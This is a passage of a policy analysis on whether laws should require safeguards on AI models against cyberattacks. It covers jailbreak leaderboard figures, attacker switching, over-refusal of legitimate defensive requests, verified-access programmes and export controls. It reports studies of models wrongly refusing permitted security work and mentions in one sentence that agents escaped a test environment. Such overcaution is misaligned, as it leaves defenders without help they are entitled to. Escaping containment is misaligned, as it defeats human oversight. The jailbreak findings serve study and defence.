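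Competition makes the problem worse, because a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. A national law can remove that pressure among the companies it covers by making them all do the same tests, but it doesn't remove pressure from companies outside its reach. Bengio and colleagues point out that governments face a similar dilemma, since they may not want to slow their own companies if other countries don't slow theirs.

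Lawsuits could also make developers pay for the damage. But victims would have to trace an attack to a particular design decision, usually without seeing the company's records. They might also have to divide the blame between the developer, the company that built the application and the attacker. That would be very difficult with a system like exploit_agent, which used several companies' models.

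The main objection to a mandate is that some developers already invest heavily in safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI spent more than a year building layered protections against misuse, mostly without a legal requirement. They sell to businesses and governments that care about security, and a scandal could badly hurt their business. Voluntary incentives are enough for some companies, so the case for a mandate depends on how far behind the others are.

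### How much safeguards differ

The best evidence comes from FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tried the same jailbreaks on four leading models in July, across five areas: biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one area.

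| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Universal jailbreaks among 500 designed by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a separate estimate of $24 for Grok on hacking alone. An attacker refused by one model can try another, so FAR.AI argues that everyone's security depends heavily on the weakest capable model attackers can reach.

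The dollar figures are for an attacker who has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend. FAR.AI also didn't check whether the answers were accurate or would have helped a real attacker. But the gap between the models is too large for these problems to explain. The automated scoring was more likely to miss a successful jailbreak than to count a failed one as a success, so the two weaker models may have done even worse than the table shows.

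Newer models don't necessarily have better protections. Grok 4.5 resisted the biological jailbreaks that an expert had found for Grok 4.3, but it had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 in each of the other four areas.

FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard that would require models to withstand known and easily discovered jailbreaks for cyberattacks and weapons capable of mass casualties. Developers could meet it with defences that other companies already use and have described publicly. FAR.AI says that failing would show that a developer had left out available protections, though passing would not prove its model secure.

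This would be a reasonable basis for a law because it sets a result that at least two companies can apparently achieve. However, the first version leaves out jailbreaks that adapt to a model's responses, and developers could train their models to resist the listed attacks without making them much safer in general. A model could also pass the test and still help with an attack like the one by the spies who used Claude Code, because they split their work into tasks that looked legitimate, while FAR.AI designed its cyber requests to be clearly harmful.

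The comparison is also several months old, and Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has since published results for newer models. It estimates that a single jailbreak attempt has a 5.7% chance of getting help with chemical weapons from Google's Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance from GPT-6.2 Astra. Those figures don't show how the models would respond to hacking requests. Whitehead (2026) reports in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that open-weight models did worst.

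A US law could cover Grok and Gemini, the two models with weaker safeguards in FAR.AI's comparison, because American companies make them. But FAR.AI's argument about the weakest model suggests that if both became as resistant as Claude, attackers would move to the next weakest model, which might be an open-weight one from China. The benefit would depend on how much better Grok and Gemini were at hacking than the models attackers could still use.

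### What a provider can do about misuse

Safeguards can be useful even if they fail to block the first harmful request. A company that hosts a model can notice suspicious activity over days or weeks and ban the account, as Anthropic did with the spies who used Claude Code. A law could require every host to monitor for misuse and to warn victims and other hosts.

Bans will prevent more attacks if some attackers need a model to carry them out. Bengio and colleagues think some do, at least among those who steal data and passwords. Skilled attackers may continue by hand.

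In the best-documented cases, however, AI companies banned the attackers' accounts only after the attackers had stolen data. Mandatory monitoring would do the most good at companies that currently monitor badly, but those companies are hard to identify. FAR.AI measured how models respond to harmful requests. Nobody has published a similar comparison of how quickly companies detect and ban attackers.

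### What a delay is worth

Safeguards on closed models can delay attackers, even if they eventually get the same abilities from open-weight models. Open-weight models have recently lagged closed ones by about four to seven months. AISI describes this lag as preparation time for defenders who can already use the best closed models.

Suppose a new closed model can exploit a flaw that affects 1,000,000 systems, and open-weight models will be able to do the same in eight months. Suppose also that the owners of 70% of the systems will have installed a fix by then. If the safeguards on the closed model work perfectly in the meantime, 700,000 systems will have the fix before attackers can use AI models to exploit the flaw. The other 300,000 will still be vulnerable, but attackers will reach that point eight months later than they would have without safeguards.

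Both figures are invented, and changing either one changes the result a lot. The next table shows the share of systems fixed by the time open models catch up, assuming that owners fix a constant proportion of the remaining systems each month.

| Time until open models catch up | Slow patching (40% in eight months) | Medium patching (70% in eight months) | Fast patching (90% in eight months) |
|---|---|---|---|
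| 4 months | 23% | 45% | 68% |
| 8 months | 40% | 70% | 90% |
| 12 months | 54% | 84% | 97% |

With medium patching, shortening the lag from eight months to four reduces the number of systems fixed in time from 700,000 to about 450,000. But with fast patching, a four-month lag protects almost as many systems as an eight-month lag does with medium patching.

The table shows the most break-ins a delay could prevent, because attackers would not have broken into every unpatched system. If they would otherwise have broken into 5% of the 700,000 systems before the owners installed the fix, the delay would prevent 35,000 break-ins.

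Real patching is less steady than the table assumes. Abbasi (2026) analysed flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*. In 2025, 35% of affected instances were still unfixed 28 days after the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% the year before. About 9% had no near-term prospect of a fix. If other flaws followed the same pattern, the first month of delay would protect up to 65% of instances, and all later months together would add at most 26 percentage points.

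Abbasi's company, Qualys, sells tools for managing vulnerabilities, so it benefits when patching looks inadequate. Verizon's annual report on data breaches, which used data from Qualys, found a similar decline. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), organisations had completely fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time for a complete fix rose from 32 to 43 days. The data predates the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research, so patching was already slowing for other reasons.

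The listed flaws are also a fairly favourable case, because defenders know about them and have a strong reason to act. For an unknown flaw, patching can't begin until somebody finds it and the software maker writes a fix. If those two steps take five months of an eight-month delay, owners have only three months to install the fix. Giving defenders early access to a model therefore makes the delay much more valuable.

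In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), Riegler, Schwall and colleagues accept that restrictions gain time but doubt that they gain much, pointing out how soon GPT-5.5 roughly matched Mythos Preview in British tests. This is a good objection to one company holding back a model by itself, but it is weaker against a law that covers every leading closed model, since GPT-5.5 would then have needed strong safeguards too.

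Delaying access to more capable models does not remove abilities that attackers already have, so its main benefit is postponing the next increase in those abilities. Epoch AI concluded that if everyone could use models like Mythos, defenders would have to patch much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks. That supports both delaying access and using the extra time to patch.

### Attackers who switch to open models

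The most common objection to a mandate is that attackers will switch to open-weight models, which often refuse very little. In May, FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that people with little skill could get past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards 98% to 100% of the time. One public jailbreak for the previous DeepSeek model still worked unchanged. The much more capable Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nothing in British tests.

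Switching to open models has drawbacks for attackers, though. The best open models need expensive hardware or someone willing to host them, and the strongest closed models are still better at hacking. Some attackers stole API keys to keep using commercial models, and one criminal attacked AI companies in the hope of reaching an unreleased version of Claude. This suggests that free models were not as good for their purposes.

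A mandate can reduce attacks even if most attackers switch to open models. Suppose safeguards block 100 attackers, each of whom would have carried out one successful attack. If 60 of them switch to an open model and half of those succeed, there will be 30 successful attacks instead of 100. If 95 switch and 95% of those succeed, there will be about 90. A mandate therefore prevents the fewest attacks when switching is easy and the open model is nearly as good as the safeguarded one. Both become more likely as the lag between open and safeguarded models shrinks.

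Switching to models run on attackers' own machines could also make attacks harder to investigate. If stricter rules push groups like the spies who used Claude Code to do this, AI companies will see less of their activity. Some attackers would lose abilities by switching, but others would just be harder to monitor.

### Whether the model matters most

Another objection is that hacking ability comes from the whole system around a model, including its tools and instructions. Riegler and colleagues tested this with a very small model that can run on a laptop. They planted nine flaws in a program of about 550 lines and had the model look for them with and without components they had built by hand.

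The full pipeline found all nine flaws. Without the hand-built components, the model could not crash the program through any of them. It identified two of the nine vulnerable lines, but correctly named the type of flaw in only one case.

The experiment shows that a whole system's score can be a poor measure of the model inside it. It doesn't show that small models are dangerous, because conventional software handled almost all of the task. The researchers had also improved the pipeline over five versions while testing it on the same nine flaws, so it would probably do worse on an unfamiliar program. They tested only one program and one size of model, and they acknowledge that a larger model might have needed less help.

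Riegler and colleagues also cite a larger experiment by other researchers, called AgentFlow. On one set of tasks, the same model's success rate ranged from about 20% to 80%, depending on the system around it. In a separate test, an open-weight model in an automatically designed system found ten unknown vulnerabilities in a web browser. These results are better evidence that the surrounding system matters on real software. However, the browser test ran on 192 AI chips for a week, more than most criminals could easily arrange.

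*AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, which Fort wrote for the startup AISLE, makes a similar case. AISLE tested small models on the flaws Anthropic had showcased. All eight small or cheap models spotted one of these flaws when given the relevant code. When six of them were given the corrected code three times each, they wrongly reported a vulnerability in 12 of the 18 runs. Only one of the eight models fully identified the problem in a subtler flaw.

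As Fort points out, a good system could filter out many of these false alarms. AISLE sells such a system, so this conclusion suits its business. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Are Mythos’ Cyber Capabilities Overstated?* agrees with sceptics that Mythos Preview wasn't dramatically ahead of GPT-5.5 on most hacking tasks, but argues that they were too dismissive of its ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities.

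Epoch AI's results support the claim about exploits. Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits also seems to have helped it avoid false alarms, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. Restricting such a model takes something useful away from attackers, even if they have good tools. But regulators who test only the model, or only one system built around it, may underestimate what someone else could do with it.

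Riegler and colleagues call restrictions necessary but not sufficient. They want whoever builds a system around a model and reports what it can do to be responsible for measuring it properly, though they acknowledge that criminals would ignore this duty.

### Tests that count refusals as failures

A mandate also needs a way to tell whether safeguards work. In another experiment, Riegler and colleagues made 225 automated jailbreak attempts on Claude Sonnet 4 and 225 on GPT-4o. An automated judge classified each attempt as a success or a failure, and one of the researchers then read every response classified as a success.

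| Model | Successes according to the automated judge | Responses with harmful content that someone could act on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 60.9% | 45.8% |

The judge often counted Claude's carefully structured refusals as successful attacks. A law banning any model with a measured jailbreak rate above 30% would have barred both models, even though one apparently gave no usable help.

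The exact figures are not very reliable. The attempts covered only three harmful tasks, one person did all the manual grading, and newer models had replaced both tested models by mid-2026. When the researchers used three other automated graders with a published scoring guide, Claude's rate was between 1.9% and 11.6% rather than zero. GPT-4o still did much worse under all three graders, so the difference between the models is more reliable than the individual figures.

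FAR.AI took more care over this problem, comparing its automated scoring with human judgements of 600 responses. The scoring wrongly counted only 2.3% of failed jailbreaks as successes, but it missed 23.6% of the successful ones. A regulator could accept some error in either direction, but would need to publish the error rates and have people check any result that could take a model off the market.

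Another weakness of a test that only rewards refusals is that a developer could pass it by making its model refuse almost everything. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that also measures whether models answer harmless requests. A legal standard would need a similar measure to avoid rewarding models that are useless to defenders.

### Which attackers a mandate would hinder

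Mandatory safeguards would probably hinder skilled states the least, because they can hire experts, build their own systems and run open-weight models on their own computers. Riegler and colleagues argue that much AI security policy targets state-backed groups and organised criminals, for whom technical expertise is not a serious barrier.

But even a skilled group can benefit from a better model. The spies who used Claude Code could build their own scaffold but still chose a commercial model. Safeguards might have forced them to use more people or attack fewer targets. China has strong models of its own, so that effect may not last. Safeguards would probably hinder a smaller state more if it lacked good models and had few AI chips.

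A mandate would hinder lone attackers and less skilled criminals the most, because many of them need a model that is ready to use. The small model's failure without its hand-built components supports this, since a novice couldn't easily build them. This benefit could fade as free hacking frameworks improve.

The effect on organised criminals is harder to predict. They can buy stolen API keys or pay a technician to run an open-weight model, but every extra step costs money and gives investigators another chance to catch them. A mandate might make small attacks unprofitable but make little difference to a group planning a multimillion-dollar theft.

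### Evidence that could settle the question

Comparing the number of attacks before and after a law took effect would not be very informative. Attacks are already increasing as models improve, so a successful law might only slow the increase. Reporting duties could even raise the number of known attacks. Bengio and colleagues also warn that incident reports are rarely enough to tell with confidence whether AI caused a trend.

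Data on which models attackers used and what they did after losing access would be more useful. Miessler's sources usually don't identify the models. If AI companies shared information about banned accounts with a trusted research body, that body could estimate how many attackers gave up, moved to another commercial service or started running their own model. It would miss some of those running their own models, so investigators would also have to look for signs of self-hosted models on victims' networks.

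Companies will probably strengthen their safeguards at different times, so researchers could compare attacks across models. If Grok became much harder to jailbreak in March while other models stayed the same, researchers could check whether attacks using Grok fell. If attacks using other models rose by a similar amount, that would suggest attackers had switched to those models.

Researchers could also directly measure the effect of switching. They could give people with different levels of skill the same legal hacking exercise, providing some with an unrestricted frontier model, others with the best open-weight model and the rest with only ordinary tools. If novices did much worse with the open-weight model than with the frontier model, safeguards on closed models would be more useful. If experts did equally well with both, a mandate would have little effect on them.

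To test the argument for delay, researchers would need to know when a closed model first exploits a flaw, when an open-weight model can do the same, how many systems have been patched by then, and when attacks began. If most owners patch in the first few weeks and the rest never do, a longer delay would add little protection.

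## What mandatory safeguards would cost, and who would control them

A safeguard that stops some attackers may still not be worth requiring by law. It also hinders defenders, and the law gives somebody the power to decide which models people may use.

### What refusals cost defenders

The most detailed count of refused defensive work comes from a student competition. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests that students wrote while defending live systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the three models refused 12.2% of them, a figure that includes answers too vague to be useful. They refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system (closing off ways to attack it), 34.3% of those about analysing malware, and none about reading logs.

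Telling a model that the work was authorised seemed to make refusal more likely. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed those statements, the refusal rate for the first group fell to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suspect that models have learned to link such claims with jailbreaks, since attackers often pretend to be security researchers. A model can't check the claim, so some suspicion is reasonable. But a refusal may cause a defensive agent working alone to fail, whereas a student could reword the request.

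All three models date from 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to current models, but the complaints have continued. After Fable 5 returned with a stricter classifier, Katie Moussouris objected in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that the classifier interfered with routine coding and debugging, which "is the daily work of defense". She also expected other American developers to make their safeguards too sensitive to avoid export controls themselves. Vague rules cause that problem more than safeguards do, because developers that don't know what officials will accept have good reason to be too strict.

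Moussouris helped renegotiate badly drafted international export controls on hacking software. As first written, they would have required a licence to share urgent information during an attack.

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that defenders need AI agents that can attack. According to the paper, agents make attacks so cheap that a criminal can profit even if most attempts fail. It argues that safeguards won't stop criminals who run their own models, so defenders should attack their own systems first to learn which attacks to expect.

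This is an argument against refusing everyone, but not against controls. Zhuo and colleagues propose confining offensive agents to audited test networks and using the findings to train agents that can only defend. Both steps look harder than they did in February, because OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July and Moonshot's attempt to filter hacking out of Kimi K3.1 Pro left most of the ability in place.

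A better refusal rule would help ordinary defenders sooner. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging a request by its technical content instead of the user's stated intent. The rule weighs how much the answer would contribute to an attack, how risky and how complex that attack is, how much the answer helps defenders, and how often legitimate users ask for it. Malware analysis would probably rate well on the last two. A regulator could require developers to measure wrongful refusals by these criteria. Harmless requests vastly outnumber malicious ones, so even an accurate classifier blocks many harmless requests.

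How much defenders lose when they are denied a strong model can also be estimated from what others did with one. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared large American firms that had Claude Mythos Preview with Chinese and Russian firms that could not get it. The firms with access more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed and took no longer to fix them. The share that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, but the number exploited did not change, so much of that fall reflects the larger number of disclosures. The extra disclosures apparently didn't help attackers, but the study doesn't show that attacks became rarer.

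Independent researchers had no access, but they adapted. After the launch, those who had worked only on the favoured firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. Mosk found no sign that they gave up. Their work may even have become more useful if it moved to code that fewer people had searched.

### Verified access

The usual answer to these complaints is to give vetted defenders a less restricted model. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* presents this as a middle course between a closed circle of partners and a public release. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) describes OpenAI's plan to extend its scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels:

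| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Testing power grids or interbank payment systems |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Most users per organisation | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

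Even the programme's lowest level includes Mythos models, and an individual can apply with a paid account and an identity document. Moussouris's prediction in the summer that most defenders would never qualify for Mythos now looks too pessimistic. The programme also addresses part of the stolen-key problem, because from 15 December members at every level can no longer use long-lived API keys.

The higher levels are harder to reach. A self-employed penetration tester can't apply for Red Team Access as an individual. A small testing firm without formal accreditation needs a year-old business registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Those are sensible checks against fraud, but they exclude skilled newcomers.

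Small organisations often hire security firms, which need separate approval to use Claude for clients. Anthropic doesn't yet approve products that let customers give the less restricted model their own instructions. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* similarly limits use to approved internal work. A hospital without its own security team therefore depends on its contractor getting approved.

An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed reasons the company might refuse an organisation, including a country's legal environment, the risk that somebody could compel the organisation to hand over access, and work mainly for military, intelligence or police customers. Each is a real security concern, but a private company is in effect judging other countries' legal systems. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, and Anthropic decides that application too.

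R Street Institute's *AI Makes the Cybersecurity Game Faster, Not New* argues that tiered access favours firms that can afford lawyers and lobbyists. The free-market think tank would rather give everyone access. It reasons that if a bank and an attacker have the same model, the bank has the advantage because it can scan its own source code. That is true of finding flaws, but the bank still has to fix them before the attacker finds one, and it can't fix software it buys from somebody else.

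Jaya Baloo makes a similar argument in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, warning that limits can widen the gap between rich organisations and the rest. She is an executive at AISLE, which sells AI tools for fixing vulnerabilities. Quick, cheap approval for ordinary defenders answers much of this objection, but it does not help a legitimate tester whom the company wrongly rejects.

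### Who should be able to block a model

A government can abuse the power to block models, and the June order against Fable 5 gave people reason to worry about this. A senior White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. The think tank CEPA noted that American and British testers had both reviewed the model before its release. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the legal authority for the order plausible but the facts unclear. The libertarian Cato Institute considered the shortage of known facts a rule-of-law problem in itself.

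The suspicion that the export controls were political is hard to dismiss. EFF, a digital-rights group, called the Pentagon's earlier measures against Anthropic "clear retaliation" for refusing to let its models run autonomous weapons or spy on Americans, and saw the export controls as more of the same. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a California court found one of the Pentagon's measures to be unconstitutional retaliation in August 2026, and an appeals court upheld another in September. Neither ruling settles why officials acted against Fable 5. But the order lasted only 18 days, so a court would probably have ruled too late to help, even if it found the order unlawful.

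Leaving the decision to companies avoids this danger but creates others. Broadband Breakfast's *Gatekeeping by AI Frontier Labs Could Leave Critical Infrastructure Exposed* reports that panellists at a June event broadly agreed that relying on AI companies' internal deliberations was not enough. A company bears little of the damage from an attack, and it owes the public no explanation for its decisions. But a defender whom Anthropic rejects can still apply to OpenAI, while a developer that the US government blocks has no comparable alternative.

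The government can intervene even if no law is passed. CFR's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* argues that without a statute, officials can only improvise with export and supply-chain powers. Since the realistic alternative to a statute is government power without rules, it is better to pass one that sets them. An article in War on the Rocks calls for a statutory security review agency with remedies proportionate to the problem.

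A fair process would need a published threshold for the level of ability that triggers a review, though officials could keep the test tasks secret. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether the government can shut down an AI developer every time somebody reports a flaw. If the threshold counted only what a jailbreak adds to other available tools, a reported flaw would not be enough on its own to trigger a review.

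The process would also need deadlines, written reasons and an appeal to someone outside the agency. In an emergency, an order could take effect immediately but lapse after a few days unless officials justified it to a judge. They could show the judge any secret evidence, such as the suspicion that a Chinese-linked group had used the Fable 5 bypass. Under this process, Anthropic would have received the technical findings at once and could have shown that weaker models produced the same results. Officials might still have won, but they would have had to explain how Fable 5 differed from those models.

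The Institute for Security and Technology notes that a US agency revising binding rules normally has to publish its proposal, take comments and explain each change. This process makes it harder for companies to shape the rules in private, but it could leave a threshold months out of date as models advance.

### What American control means for allies

Even a fair process for Anthropic would not necessarily protect a British hospital that uses its models, because the hospital would have no part in the case. *Sovereign by necessity?*, by Woodward and Rogoyski, addresses this problem, arguing that access to the best models is becoming part of national cyber defence, that another government can now withdraw it within days, and that few countries can build a substitute. An ally could lose the best defensive tools while attackers kept using jailbroken or open-weight models.

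Woodward and Rogoyski use Britain as their main example. It has strong AI researchers and a respected testing body, but no frontier developer of its own, since Google's parent company owns DeepMind. Its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Britain can run models, test them and adapt them to its needs, but spending can't guarantee that the US government will keep American models available. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore consider its remaining weakness more diplomatic than technical.

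They want allies to negotiate for published criteria, consultation before a restriction, exemptions and remedies. When a government cuts off general access to a model, it could keep the model available to allied security agencies, infrastructure operators and incident responders. The first relaxation of the June order did little of this and mainly helped approved American organisations.

The closest historical parallel is satellite navigation. The United States could deny its GPS signal to others in a crisis, and that possibility was enough for Europe to build Galileo, even though the two had been allies for decades. An AI equivalent of Galileo would cost far more to keep up to date, because AI models, unlike navigation satellites, can become obsolete in months.

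Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that nobody should read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. He is probably right about the intention, since the order cut off Americans too. But a hospital planning for an outage has to consider whether access could be cut off again, whatever the motive.

According to Lawfare, the Chinese competitor Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised it as available across borders, and the Japanese competitor Sakana promoted a model "without the risk of export controls". Training a frontier model takes much longer than a day, so the order can have affected only the timing and the marketing. But if more allies choose such models, American safeguards will cover fewer users.

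Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge several limits to the argument. Sorting logs, reviewing code and deciding which patches to install first don't usually need the newest model. Most successful break-ins still exploit basic security failings. Britain would probably lose little security in a three-week interruption, but a year without new models would be much more serious.

The US government also influences routine access. Anthropic reviews every application for its highest level of access with the US government, so a British team that wants to use that access to test Britain's power grid needs US cooperation. Anthropic says it is working with the government to admit more organisations abroad.

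### A tester that runs late

A deadline protects developers from indefinite delay, but the law has to specify what happens if the government misses it. Under OpenAI's June proposal for mandatory testing, a developer could release its model without penalty if CAISI missed the deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that the requirement would be weakest when the agency was most overloaded. It suggests a time-limited extension instead.

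Suppose CAISI could test 20 models a year and developers submitted 30. With automatic release, ten models a year would go on sale untested. If every model had to wait for approval, the queue would grow by ten a year. An extension would help with a temporary rush, but not with a permanent shortage. CAISI would have to hire more testers, or Congress would have to exempt minor updates so that testers could concentrate on models with large gains in ability.

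The institute estimated that the House draft published in June implied about $100 million a year for CAISI. It expects a shortage of experts and classified computer systems to limit CAISI more than the computing needed for tests. Most of the experts work for the companies they would be testing, which pay more than the government. CAISI would therefore need rules on conflicts of interest and on staff returning to industry.

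Agreeing on definitions can take even longer than hiring. Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyber incidents that affect infrastructure, and four years later officials still hadn't settled which incidents must be reported. A regulator would do better to start with a narrow test that it can run on time. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* supports the administration's 30-day review and calls for it to be as transparent as possible. That transparency would also let outsiders see whether the testers were keeping up.

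### Which companies should carry the duties

Compliance has fixed costs, which are easier for large companies to bear. If audits, tests and lawyers cost $20 million a year, that is 4% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.1% for one earning $20 billion. The state laws therefore place their heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million. But the institute compares such requirements to a tollbooth that a startup reaches just as it begins to compete with the leaders. Phasing in the duties, or having the government pay for the tests, would ease the sudden increase in costs.

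Revenue is also a poor measure of danger, since a small company can publish a very capable model. Computing thresholds catch some of these cases but become outdated. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, the performance that takes 10²⁶ operations today, which is California's threshold, would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in two years. A model built then with that performance would fall below California's threshold and only just above the EU's. A better design would use size to decide which models get tested, and the test results to decide which safeguards they need.

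A model's developer controls its training and is the only company that can test it before anybody else has it, but the developer isn't always the right company to regulate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also treats companies as developers if they greatly extend a model's abilities, whether through more training or by adding tools. That definition would include some companies that build scaffolds, which makes sense when the scaffold accounts for much of the danger. It should not cover every programmer who connects a model to a search engine, and it won't reach criminals who write their own scaffolds.

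Hosts are better placed to watch for misuse because they see the requests. In a letter that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, a startup association points out that hosts can also verify users, keep logs and limit how fast people send requests.

When one company builds a model and another hosts it, both have to cooperate on safeguards. Anthropic restricts its verification programme on Amazon's Bedrock service because Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of the requests that automated systems flag. If a law made only Anthropic responsible, Anthropic would depend on Amazon in order to comply. The law should assign each duty to the company that can carry it out, so developers would test models before release and hosts would monitor their use afterwards.

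### Alternatives to rules on models

Faster patching works whatever model the attacker uses, which is a large advantage over any safeguard on a model. CSIS wants Congress to fund repairs for open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities, and to require or strongly encourage security checks across government and civilian networks. An article in Lawfare compares restricted releases to a pandemic lockdown, which gains time that is wasted unless somebody distributes the vaccine. Woodward and Rogoyski think that for a country with little money, a pound spent on basic security almost certainly buys more protection today than one spent on training a model.

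Patching can fall behind the discovery of flaws. The large firms in Mosk's study kept up with their extra discoveries, but his data don't show whether customers installed the fixes. Volunteers who maintain free software have far fewer people to do the work, and some weaknesses, such as those in widely used cryptography, can take years to fix. Additional money is better spent on patching than on most rules for models, but patching doesn't show what the next model will be able to do, so it can't replace testing before release.

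A government could also make software companies pay for damage caused by flaws they should have found. That would put the cost on those best able to remove the flaws. AI strengthens the case because companies have less excuse for never searching their code when a search is cheap. But liability works slowly, since old programs stay in use for years and some of their makers no longer exist. It also wouldn't have helped against exploit_agent, which attacked flaws that the software makers had already fixed. A law aimed at that problem would have to hold website owners partly responsible if they don't install updates.

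Prosecution punishes the people who commit the crime and doesn't inconvenience defenders. But it requires finding the attackers and getting them into court, which is unlikely when they work for a foreign state and difficult when they are anonymous. It is most useful against individuals and small groups in countries that cooperate with each other. To identify them, investigators will often need an AI company's account records, which don't exist when an attacker runs a downloaded model.
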